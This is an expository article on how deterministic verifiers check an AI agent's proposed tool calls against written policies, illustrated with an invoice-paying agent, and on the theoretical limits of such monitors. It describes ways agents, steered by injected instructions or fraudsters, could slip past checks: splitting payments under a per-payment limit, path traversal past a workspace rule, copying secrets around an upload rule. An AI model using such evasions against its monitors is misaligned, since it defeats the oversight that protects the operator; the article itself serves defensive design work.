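# What deterministic verification can guarantee when a probabilistic model makes the proposals

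## How propose-and-check systems work

A propose-and-check system divides a job between two programs. The first, usually a large language model, proposes the next step, such as paying a bill, canceling a booking, or running a command. The second is an ordinary program that checks the proposal against written rules and accepts or rejects it. Engineers use the same arrangement when a model writes software or mathematical proofs and a checker examines the finished work. The clearest example is an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools such as a booking database or a payments interface.

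Agents need a checker because they break rules even when they have been given the text of those rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran agents on simulated airline service tasks. Each agent had the airline's policy as a text, but some of its tools would carry out any well-formed request, including one to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow to be cancelled. With a small model, gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool raised an error. A stricter prompt makes such failures less likely, but Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that a prompt cannot stop an action once the model has proposed it. A program that stands between the model and the tool can. Since nobody can predict what the model will propose, how much that program can guarantee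 depends on how it is connected to the model and the tools.

### The parts

For example, a company might let an agent pay its suppliers. The agent can read invoices, emails and delivery notes, but it can move the company's money only by proposing `pay(payee, amount, invoice)`. Three rules apply. The payee must be on the company's list of approved suppliers. The invoice must be unpaid and must come from that payee for exactly the proposed amount. The day's payments must not exceed $5,000 in total.

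The agent here is the *proposer*. The design does not depend on the agent being reliable, and it may make mistakes or follow instructions that a fraudster hid in an email. The *verifier* is the deterministic program that accepts or refuses each proposal, and the *policy* is the set of rules it applies, written in a form that a computer can evaluate. Applying these rules requires more information than the proposal contains, so the verifier also keeps a *state*: the supplier list, the invoices with their amounts and status, and the total paid so far today. An accepted payment causes a *transition*, which is a change in the state. The invoice goes from open to paid, and the total rises.

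The policy governs transitions because a request can be well formed and still be forbidden. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for tool-using agents built around this distinction. It runs in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also state theorems about programs and have a computer check the proofs. Whether LEANGUARD permits a call can depend on the contents of the database, on earlier actions, on what a customer has approved, or on whether the agent already tried the same operation. The verifier takes these facts from the live database and its own log. It does not accept text from the agent or from a tool's output as evidence, so a model cannot satisfy a confirmation rule by writing that the customer has confirmed.

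Designers can choose how much of the past the state holds. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole sequence of completed tool calls; its monitor appends the proposed call and tests every rule against the longer sequence. Kaptein and colleagues prefer to reduce the history to a few running values that the verifier updates at each step. For the example policies in their paper, this loses nothing that the rules need. The daily total in the invoice example is one such value. The verifier can use it to apply the cap without a record of the individual payments.

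### One step through the cycle

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, call the basic procedure an intercept-evaluate-commit cycle. Two functions define it. The first, Δ, takes the current state *s* and a proposed tool call *t* and returns the state that would follow:

*s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*)

The other, Π, is the policy. It takes a state and returns either Allow or Block. When a proposal arrives, the verifier computes *s′* and applies Π to it before anything happens in the outside world. If Π returns Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. If Π returns Block, the tool does not run, *s* remains the current state, and the agent receives a reason to use in its next attempt.

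Suppose the company has already paid out $3,200 today, and the agent proposes `pay(Northgate Paper, $1,400, 1041)`. The verifier holds the call and computes the state that would result, in which invoice 1041 is paid and the day's total is $4,600. It accepts the call because Northgate is on the supplier list, invoice 1041 is an open Northgate invoice for $1,400, and the new total is under $5,000. The payment then goes out, and the recorded total becomes $4,600.

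Next the agent proposes `pay(Harlow Freight, $600, 1042)`. Harlow is also an approved supplier, and invoice 1042 is open and for the right amount. But the projected total is $5,200, which is over the $5,000 daily limit, so the verifier refuses the payment and discards the projection. The total stays at $4,600 and invoice 1042 stays open. The same proposal may well pass tomorrow, when the total resets to zero. A short proof can show that a verifier that works this way never lets the day's total exceed $5,000, whatever the agent proposes.

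Π depends only on *s′*, the state after the payment, but the invoice rule depends on whether the invoice was still open before it. Including a ledger in the state that lists each payment with its invoice number solves this problem. The rule then says that no two payments in the ledger share an invoice and that each payment matches its invoice in payee and amount, which the verifier can check from *s′* alone. LEANGUARD instead gives its decision function the proposed call, the relevant facts and the history together. It allows a call exactly when at least one permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all of these checks ran without error.

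The formula also doesn't specify when the state should change. A payment takes time, and the bank's reply may get lost. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that developers can attach to an existing agent, makes one check before each proposed call and updates its state after an allowed call returns. LEANGUARD enters a reservation in its log before the tool runs. If the connection drops just after Northgate's $1,400 leaves the account, the agent may propose the payment again because it received no reply. A verifier that changed its state only after a reply would still list invoice 1041 as open and the total as $3,200, so it would allow Northgate to be paid twice. LEANGUARD keeps the reservation, and any quota the operation used, while the outcome is unknown, so the repeat fails. But if the money never left the account, the reservation blocks a payment that should go out.

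These systems differ in their rule languages and bookkeeping, but they all use the same condition for action. *ActGov* (2026), another verifier for agents, states that the external tool runs "if and only if" the verdict is to allow.

### The reference monitor

The cycle is much older than language models. Solko-Breslin and colleagues trace it to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them could write and run their own programs. Anderson's panel therefore had to assume that some user was malicious and would submit whatever program did the most damage. The panel proposed checking every reference a running program made to data, a device or another program against a list of what its user was authorized to do, rather than vetting the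 programs themselves. It called this idea a *reference monitor*.

Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, it must check every reference, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise there is no basis for certifying the system as secure. The report applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would have violated the third requirement, because the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine in full.

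In today's systems, the language model takes the place of the malicious user. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use almost the same threat model, in which an attacker may know the entire policy and influence everything the agent reads, but cannot bypass the monitor or rewrite its rules. Policies, however, have become more expressive. Anderson illustrated the idea with a table that listed users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. A fixed table like this cannot express a daily cap, because whether another $600 can go out depends on what went out earlier that day. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat ordinary access control as a special case in which the policy ignores the agent's previous steps.

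### Deterministic, correct and proved

A verifier is deterministic if the same input always gets the same verdict. The state is part of the input, so a verifier that rejects Harlow's $600 this afternoon and accepts it tomorrow morning is still deterministic. Kaptein and colleagues require this property so that anyone auditing a decision can recompute it from the recorded path, the proposed action and the state at the time. If two runs of the same task end in different verdicts, the agent took different paths. Their policy functions return a probability of violation, so a deterministic calculation can still express uncertainty about the world. The common alternative is a second language model that judges the first one's proposals. Such judges are easy to deploy, as He and colleagues grant, but their verdicts are themselves probabilistic and come with no formal guarantee.

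Determinism is easy to achieve, but it doesn't make a verifier correct. If somebody had mistakenly entered the daily cap as $50,000, the verifier would allow $49,000 of payments every day, and an auditor who recomputed its decisions would find that each one complied with the cap as entered. In a real case, Reddy and colleagues placed four deterministic checks in front of the airline tools, each a small function that reads the database and inspects a proposed change. The check on cancellations fired 161 times, and their audit found it right every time. Another check, though just as deterministic, had a precision of 5%, which means that about 19 in every 20 of its refusals were mistakes.

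A verifier can be wrong in two ways. It can accept something that violates its *specification*, which is any formal statement of the requirements (a policy is the specification for transitions), or it can refuse an acceptable proposal, which is called a *false refusal*. A verifier is *sound* if it never makes the first error, but soundness does not limit false refusals. A program that refused every payment would be sound, and Kaptein and colleagues note that, in their own framework, an engine that blocks all tasks reduces both expected violations and useful work to zero.

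Designers have to choose between these errors when a check crashes, for example because a database record lacks an amount. Reddy and colleagues' airline checks let the call through, so that bugs in the checks would not cause new false refusals. LEANGUARD refuses the call unless every relevant check finishes without error. Letting the call through may be sensible in an experiment on task success, but it gives up soundness, because a forbidden call can pass whenever the check that should have caught it crashes.

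A formal proof can show that code applies its rules correctly in every possible case, which neither determinism nor testing can do. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their policy language separately from the code, in a temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about the order of events. They then proved that the code's verdict agrees with that meaning for every possible history. The proof does not show that the rules themselves are right, so a proved verifier with the mistyped cap would still enforce $50,000. An authoring aid based on a language model drafted LEANGUARD's rules for its customer-service tests, and people then corrected them by hand. Sankar and colleagues state that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions in this step. Two of the 45 rules are stricter than the written policy. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped in the experiments, 164 were stopped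 only by those two rules. Measured against the original policy, these look like false refusals, even though the verifier's proofs are valid.

### Two claims about the payments

For He and colleagues, a successful run must have both *conformance* and *utility*. Conformance means that every tool call kept to its contract and the whole sequence kept to the policy. Utility means that the environment ends up in the state the task required. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. Their safe success rate counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and its plan satisfied the safety property. Sankar and colleagues record the two separately, taking task completion from the benchmark's score and compliance from their verifier's verdicts. The verifier never uses the benchmark's reference solutions.

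For the invoice agent, the conformance claim is that no accepted payment broke a rule, and the outcome claim is that the company paid the right suppliers for goods that arrived. Harlow's bill shows the difference. The verifier refused it and no rule was broken, but a haulier who may have delivered on time is still waiting for $600. An agent without a verifier would have paid Harlow and broken the cap, and might have done exactly what the company wanted. The Northgate payment satisfied all three rules, but the verifier's state doesn't record whether any paper arrived, and a forged invoice entered in the books would also have passed. Examining the verifier, its policy, its records and its control over the payments interface is enough to establish the conformance claim, but establishing the outcome claim also requires someone to check the warehouse for the goods.

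## Why a guarantee can hold for every possible proposal

The claim that no accepted payment will ever break a rule covers every possible proposal, including ones a fraudster may design next year. Because tests cover only the proposals somebody tried, establishing the claim requires a proof that treats the proposal as an unknown, much as a proof in algebra can hold for every number *x*. Such a proof needs no estimate of how likely any proposal is.

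### The proof for the daily cap

Let *T* be the total, in dollars, that the verifier has recorded today. *T* starts at 0. A payment of *a* dollars goes through only if *T* + *a* is at most 5,000, and *T* + *a* then becomes the new total.

*T* can never exceed 5,000. The proof is by induction, which means showing that a statement is true at the start and that no single step can make it false. At the start *T* is 0, which is under the cap. Suppose *T* is at most 5,000 just before some proposal. If the verifier refuses the proposal, *T* does not change. If it accepts, *T* becomes *T* + *a*, and the verifier accepts only when that sum is at most 5,000. These are the only two outcomes, so *T* is still at most 5,000 after any number of proposals. The midnight reset also keeps *T* under the cap, because it sets *T* to 0. A statement that is true at the start and stays true after every accepted transition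 is called an *invariant*.

The proof needs only two cases to cover infinitely many amounts, because it sorts the steps by the verifier's verdict rather than the size of the payment. It also doesn't depend on how the agent chose *a*. An attacker who studies every refusal and adjusts the next attempt still produces a sequence of proposals, and the proof holds for all sequences. The probability that *T* ends up above 5,000 is therefore zero under any probability distribution over the proposals.

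Other invariants take more care to prove. The company's accountant cares more about *S*, the sum of the payments in the ledger, than about *T*. An induction on "*S* is at most 5,000" fails because the verifier checks *T* + *a*, and the induction hypothesis doesn't rule out that *T* and *S* differ. If *S* were 4,600 while *T* was 0, the verifier would accept another $5,000. The induction works on the stronger statement that *T* equals *S* and both are at most 5,000. Both start at 0, an accepted payment adds *a* to each, and a refused payment changes neither. The stronger statement is easier to prove because each step of the induction can also assume that *T* equals *S*.

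"Every proposal" also needs a definition. Suppose the payments interface accepted negative amounts, perhaps for corrections. After $5,000 of real payments, a payment of −$3,000 would lower *T* to $2,000 and allow another $3,000 of payments. The theorem about *T* would still be true, but if the bank ignored the negative payment, $8,000 would have left the account. Programmers prevent this by giving the proposal a *type*, a declaration of which values it can take, so that an amount must be a positive number. The proof then covers every value of that type.

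### What an error rate leaves open

Developers more often describe an agent's reliability with an error rate. Matt Garman, chief executive of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), did so at the company's re:Invent conference in December 2026 to explain why customers hesitate to let agents work alone. According to the technology news site ITWeb, he said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops gives a success rate of about 35%. The exact figure is slightly higher, because if each step succeeds with probability 0.999, then 1,000 steps in a row succeed with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 99% of such runs to finish without an error, the rate would have to fall to about one error in 100,000 steps.

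This calculation describes an imagined agent, although the headline of TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* presents it as a finding about real ones. It assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate at every step, but real errors may cluster. An average error rate of 0.1% could mean that one run in every thousand goes wrong at every step and the others are perfect, in which case 99.9% of runs are clean. It could also mean that every run contains exactly one error at a random step, in which case no run is clean. An error rate measured on ordinary invoices also reveals little about how the agent will behave when somebody writes an invoice to mislead it.

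None of these uncertainties affects the proof for the cap, which holds after a million proposals just as it does after one. But the proof covers only one rule, while Garman's 35% is the share of runs in which the agent does everything right. Adding a verifier to his imagined agent would not raise that share to 100%, because the verifier would still let the agent pay an open March invoice when the manager had asked for the April one.

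Garman was introducing Greenlight, a service that checks an agent's tool calls against a customer's rules. In its launch post, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, AWS promises that agents using it "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks." Bice, an AWS speaker, gave a more careful account, reported in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. Greenlight turns the rules into formulas and searches the possible combinations of tool calls for one that breaks a rule. If such a combination exists, the customer sees it as a counterexample. If none exists, that amounts to a proof, but only for the rules and the system the customer has described.

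### A theorem about any model

The cap is one rule in an imaginary company, but *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a general theorem of the same kind. The paper ranks safety guarantees by the situations they cover. When testers try to provoke bad behavior from a model, they learn about the inputs they tried. Safety training can at best support claims about some assumed distribution of inputs. A universal guarantee covers every action the model could emit. Moon and Varshney argue that no method that works on the model itself can provide one, because all such methods depend on what the model has learned.

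They therefore verify the *agentic framework*, the ordinary software that carries a model's outputs to its tools. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that tries to prove that code meets the conditions programmers write alongside it. In the Dafny source, the language model appears as a procedure with no body. Its declaration specifies the type of its result, `Action`, but not which action it will return. Dafny then has to prove that the code using the result meets its conditions for every value of that type. This treatment is called *havoc* semantics, and a model treated this way is an *oracle*, meaning that the proof assumes nothing about how it produces its answers.

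The framework itself becomes a transition system. In state *s*, an action *a* from the model leads to a *boundary event* *e* and a next state *s′*. The boundary event is whatever the framework does to the outside world, such as sending a payment order, and a refused action produces an event with no effect. The policy is a condition on all four:

Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*)

If the policy checked only *s′*, a faulty program could send Harlow its $600 without recording the payment, and the state would still appear compliant. Because the condition also includes *e*, the theorem covers what the framework emits as well as what it records.

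Real frameworks are too messy for a direct proof, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions. One is an abstract model that contains little more than the safety rules. The other describes how the framework actually operates. For the invoice agent, the abstract model might hold only the number *T*, while the operational description would include the ledger and the orders sent to the bank. The link between them is a *forward-simulation refinement*, which has three conditions:

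- The two descriptions start in matching states. An empty ledger matches *T* = 0.
- Whenever they are in matching states and the framework responds to an action, the abstract model can respond to the same action with a matching event and arrive in a matching state. When the framework enters Northgate's $1,400 in the ledger and sends the order, the abstract model adds 1,400 to *T* and emits "paid 1,400".
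- If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the framework's step obeys the real one. A ledger that adds up to *T* is within the cap whenever *T* is.

By the soundness theorem, if the abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and the framework refines the abstract model in this sense, then the framework obeys the real policy at every step, whatever oracle is attached to it. The proof starts with an arbitrary oracle and any run it could produce. The starting states match, and the second condition gives a matching abstract step for each step of the real run, so these steps form an abstract run with the same actions. This abstract run obeys the abstract policy because the abstract model does so for every sequence of actions. The third condition then implies that every step of the real run obeys the real policy.

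An oracle in this theorem is any function that picks the next action from the history so far. This includes a model that plans far ahead, or one that proposes harmless actions for 900 steps and a harmful one at the 901st. It also includes a language model that samples its outputs at random, because the model is such a function once its random draws are fixed.

Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. That is correct for everything inside the theorem, but the theorem depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. They list the policy, the definitions of "matching", Dafny and its compiler, the small piece of code that passes the model's actions to the framework, and the assumption that the model can affect the world only through the framework. The trusted base does not include the model or its training. But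 a more capable model may be better at finding a mistake in the trusted base, so the practical risk can grow with capability even though the theorem remains true.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework. A PocketFlow program is a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node. The verified part is this dispatch loop.

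Under the policy, the agent may read only files inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. As with *T* and *S*, Dafny needed a stronger invariant to prove by induction that these limits hold. One of the invariant's extra clauses relates the length of the recorded history to the step counter.

The experiment used two programs, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before it answers, with two runs for each. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. It proved every final obligation, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. The Dafny compiler then translated the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney gave the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. They needed this test because the theorem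 is about the Dafny description, and no proof connects that description to everything that happens when Python runs on a real machine, including timing and concurrency.

The paper presents this as the first known deductive verification of an agentic framework. The verified interface is very small, with only four types of action. The tool rule checks only whether a tool is on the list, not what the agent does with it, so if `pay` were on the list, the policy would permit a payment of any size. Enforcing the $5,000 cap would require an action that carries an amount and a state that includes a running total. The file rule is also less strict than it sounds. The published theorem states it as a condition on how the path begins. If that is a plain text comparison, `/workspace/../payroll` passes, although on most systems it leads to a folder outside the workspace. Some other code would have to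 resolve the path first.

More types of action mean more cases to prove, and Moon and Varshney leave open whether the method scales to an interface with dozens of types and more complicated logic. A single very general action can be a larger problem, because the theorem may then guarantee almost nothing. If one action type is "run this shell command", a proof can establish that the agent ran only shell commands, but a shell command can do nearly anything. Moon and Varshney accept this and conclude that safety work should move towards designing narrow interfaces. Narrow interfaces have a real drawback, since developers often give agents a shell because they cannot list in advance what the agent will need.

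### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several results in the theory of computation seem to contradict guarantees of this kind. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether what it does when it runs has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

A perfect safety checker, one that could tell for any program whether it will ever call a certain unsafe function, cannot exist because it would solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop, and no procedure can do this for all programs. Given any program *p* that does not itself call the unsafe function, one can write a new program that first runs *p* and then calls the function. The new program calls the function exactly when *p* stops, so the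 checker's answer would reveal whether *p* stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues used this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They reasoned that a superintelligent system would be general enough to run any program, so making it safe would require a checker for arbitrary programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem is about a procedure for all programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. On this view, an AI system could be designed so that it never runs arbitrary subroutines.

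The reply is right about the mathematics, but it requires an AI whose own code people can analyze, and nobody designed today's large language models with that in mind. In a propose-and-check system, the verifier is the only program that anyone has to analyze, so the proposer can be as unpredictable as Alfonseca and colleagues feared. The verifier checks whether *T* + *a* is at most 5,000, which takes one addition and one comparison and doesn't require predicting the proposer. A verifier that checks every call to the unsafe function before it runs can also handle the program built from *p*. It rejects the call that arrives if *p* stops, and no call arrives if *p* runs forever, so it doesn't have to determine whether *p* stops.

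Rice's theorem matters again when the proposal is a program. Suppose the invoice agent writes a script that will pay suppliers all night with direct access to the bank, and the verifier has to approve the script before it starts. No verifier can correctly sort all such scripts into safe and unsafe. But a verifier can accept a script only when it finds a proof that the script is safe, and refuse in every other case, including when a ten-second search finds no proof. This verifier always gives an answer, and it is sound because it never accepts an unsafe script. Rice's theorem does not rule it out, because the theorem concerns verifiers that accept every safe script and refuse every unsafe one.

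Rice's theorem implies that a sound verifier that always answers must refuse some safe scripts, because one that refused none would be the perfect checker that cannot exist. It must in fact refuse infinitely many. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and so build a perfect checker. Most of these scripts may be of no interest to anyone, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often a company's agent would write one. The company could also avoid the problem by removing the script's direct access to the bank and making it submit each payment as a separate proposal, so that the verifier only has to add *a* to *T*, as before.

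A more recent objection starts from the amount of information in a proposal. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes the input to an AI system, its output and the policy together as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for the statement that the output complies. The *Kolmogorov complexity* *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will do. Hasan's theorem says that for any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list, there is a threshold above which the system cannot prove any statement of the form

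*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*

If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*, a short program could go through the system's proofs one by one, stop at the first that establishes such a statement for the chosen *n*, and print the *x* in it. The only part of this program that changes with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes very little space to write down (one million takes about 20 binary digits). For large *n*, the program is much shorter than *n*. But it prints *x*, and the system has proved that no program that short can print *x*. This is a contradiction, because a sound system proves only true statements.

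The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. It shows that the system cannot prove the two halves of the statement together, and the obstacle is the half about complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that formal systems cannot prove high complexity, even with no policy involved. A verifier needs to prove only *P*(*x*), not anything about *K*(*x*), and *P*(*x*) can be easy to prove for strings of any complexity. If the agent attached a million random digits to a payment as a memo, the proposal would be very complex, but the verifier would still check the cap with one addition.

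Hasan's conclusion fails for a simple policy under which a string complies if its first digit is 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and some of them are arbitrarily complex. Yet anyone can certify each one by checking its first digit. The conclusion does hold for some harder policies, such as "this program never stops", but there it follows from the halting problem, not from complexity.

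Hasan recommends that each proposal arrive with its own proof, so that the verifier only has to check it. This can save a lot of work, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. It does not remove the limit, since the proposer cannot attach a proof that does not exist in the system the verifier accepts. If a compliant proposal has no such proof, then, as with Rice's theorem, the verifier refuses something it could safely have accepted, but the guarantee about what it does accept is unaffected.

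Some commercial products already refuse anything that nobody has approved. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight denies an agent all tools and network destinations until the customer's team allows them. Before accepting a new rule, the team can also see which of the agent's recorded calls the rule would have blocked. The team may therefore find some false refusals in advance, but only among the kinds of call the agent has already made.

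## Which requirements can be enforced one step at a time

A verifier can keep the day's total under $5,000 by checking it each time the agent proposes a payment. The company also wants to pay everyone it owes, but checking individual payments can't ensure that. At each decision, the verifier has information about past steps and the pending one, but not about what the agent will propose next or whether it will propose anything. This limits the requirements that even a well-written verifier can enforce.

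### Safety and liveness

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A *property* is the set of runs that satisfy a requirement.

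A property *P* is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point that no later step can repair. Writing *σᵢ* for the first *i* states of a run *σ*, the definition is:

if *σ* is not in *P*, then there is an *i* such that *σᵢβ* is not in *P* for any continuation *β*

The daily cap fits this definition. If the total goes over $5,000, one particular payment took it there, and nothing that happens afterwards changes that. A liveness property is one that every finite beginning *α* can still satisfy:

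for every *α* there is a continuation *β* such that *αβ* is in *P*

"The company eventually pays every due invoice" is a liveness property. Even if Harlow has waited a year for its $600, the company could still pay tomorrow, so no finite record can show that the requirement was violated.

Liveness is a weaker requirement than it may seem, because it sets no limit on delay. Suppose invoices worth $6,000 fall due every day and the company pays $5,000 a day, oldest first, so the backlog grows by $1,000 a day. An invoice that falls due at the end of the first year waits more than ten weeks, and one that falls due at the end of the tenth year waits about two years. The requirement still holds because the company pays every invoice eventually.

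Many requirements mix the two kinds. "The company pays each due invoice exactly once" has a safety part, that it never pays one twice, and a liveness part, that it pays each at least once. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every run whose finite beginnings can all be extended to runs in *P*. The liveness part contains every run in *P* and every run outside the safety part, so a run that belongs to both parts must be in *P*. The second part is a liveness property because any beginning that can be extended to a run in *P* has a continuation in that part, and all continuations of any other beginning lie outside the safety part. A designer can therefore split any requirement on individual runs into a part that a verifier may be able to enforce and a part that needs some other mechanism.

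### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. He called such mechanisms execution monitors. They include reference monitors and firewalls.

The proof starts from the fact that a monitor observes only one run at a time, so its test must apply to each run separately. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must reject it, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might stop there. Any rejection must also come after finitely many steps. A requirement that a monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

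The theorem rules out enforcing "the company eventually pays every due invoice". Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce, in which a monitor prevents a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, the invoice verifier could reject every proposal other than Harlow's $600, but it could not make the agent propose that payment.

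Schneider's monitors end the program, whereas the invoice verifier refuses a step and lets the agent try again. Schneider found that letting monitors do the same does not enlarge the set of policies they can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies the theory to tool-using agents, also uses a gate that allows or refuses each call before it runs and does not end the run.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, most importantly deadlines. "The company pays every invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because a violation is evident on day 31. A monitor can report the violation but cannot prevent it, because it can block payments but cannot stop time from passing. Schneider made this point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may have to wait for a resource. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping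 the program before the count runs out.

The company could use the same device to allow at most ten other payments while an invoice is overdue. After the tenth, the verifier would refuse every payment except the one for the overdue invoice. But if that invoice is for $6,000, the cap blocks it too, and the agent can never pay anyone again, even though both rules are working correctly. Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce all their policies at once. This is because each monitor can only remove possible runs, which never violates a safety property, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any useful run will remain.

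### Holding actions back

Besides refusing an action, a program between the agent and the bank could withhold it or insert actions of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors with these abilities, called *edit automata*, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They required a monitor to be *transparent* as well as sound. A transparent monitor preserves any run that already obeys the policy, so it cannot simply block everything.

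Suppose a company importing a shipment wants to pay both the freight and the customs duty or neither. After the freight payment alone, the run violates the rule, but paying the duty would repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. A verifier that can only accept or refuse must either accept the freight payment and risk the agent never proposing the duty, or refuse it and also stop agents that were about to pay both. An edit automaton can withhold the freight payment, let the agent continue as if it had gone out, and send both payments once the agent proposes the duty. Databases use the same idea when they make a group of changes permanent only after the whole group has succeeded.

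Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata, a kind of monitor, can enforce a class of requirements called *infinite renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The monitor withholds actions until the run reaches an acceptable point, then releases them and starts withholding again. An acceptable run keeps reaching such points, so the monitor eventually releases every action. The theorem assumes that the monitor can compute whether a finite run is acceptable, and that doing nothing is acceptable. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

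Paying every due invoice remains outside it. In a busy company, new invoices fall due before the agent has paid the old ones, so the company always owes money. Even if the agent eventually pays every invoice, there is no point at which all the due invoices have been paid. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern in a program that always opens another file before closing the previous one. The program eventually closes every file, but a monitor that waits until no file is open will wait forever.

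The company could write an ordinary program that pays each approved invoice on its due date. Payment would no longer depend on the agent's proposals, but the program would be doing the agent's job rather than checking it, and payment would still require the program to run and the account to have enough money.

Withholding also fails when the agent needs a response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email and still receive the reply. Similarly, if the customs office requires the bank's reference for the freight payment, the monitor has to send that payment first. If neither payment depends on the other, the company can avoid edit automata by giving the agent a single action that pays both bills. An ordinary verifier can accept or refuse that action as a whole, provided the bank executes the two payments together.

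### What the verifier has to remember

Suppose the company replaces its daily cap with a $1,000 limit on each payment. An agent under a fraudster's influence can then send $6,000 in six payments. Lowering the limit would not fix this, because a stateless verifier gives the same call the same verdict every time. If it accepts a payment once, it will accept it again, and enough repetitions will exceed any daily cap. A stateless verifier can therefore enforce a daily cap only by refusing every payment.

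A fraudster can stay within a $5,000 daily cap and still take $100,000 in 20 days. Stopping this requires a limit on the total over a longer period. The verifier's state has to include the past information each rule depends on.

Schneider represents this memory as a *security automaton*, which has a set of states and a table of the steps it permits in each. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that means "no file read" and permits everything there. Reading a file moves it to a second state, where the table has no entry for sending a message, so the monitor blocks any attempt to send one. An automaton for a running total needs a state for every possible total, and some rules require memory that grows without limit. Schneider did not expect this to matter much in practice, because the policies people enforced needed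 little storage.

*Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, contrasts two ways to control uploads. The first is a list of files the agent may upload. If the list identifies files only by name, the agent could copy the server data from `data/servers.csv` into an approved file and upload it. The second is a rule that the agent must not upload a file it copied from `data/servers.csv` unless it has rewritten the copy since. This rule would block that upload, as long as the agent copies and writes files through separate tools. If the agent has only a general shell, the verifier receives each step as a line of text, and the rule can only approximate what its author intended.

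Most verifiers use little of the past, though in theory they could use all of it. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring was the most mature enforcement method in the studies they surveyed, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a task.

### Requirements that compare possible runs

The rule about `data/servers.csv` tracks copies of the file, not the information in them, so an agent could evade it by reading the file and typing the passwords into a new one. The company's real requirement is that secrets do not influence what outsiders see. No monitor can test that exactly, because the answer depends on runs that did not happen.

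Suppose the company wants to hide from Harlow whether its bank balance is low. Harlow sees only whether its money arrives in the morning or the afternoon. If the agent tosses a coin to choose the time, either time can occur with either balance, and Harlow learns nothing about the balance. If the agent instead always pays in the afternoon when the balance is low and in the morning when it is high, Harlow can work out from the time whether the balance is low. But each of these runs could also have happened under the coin toss, so a verifier that checks only one run cannot distinguish the leaking system from the safe one.

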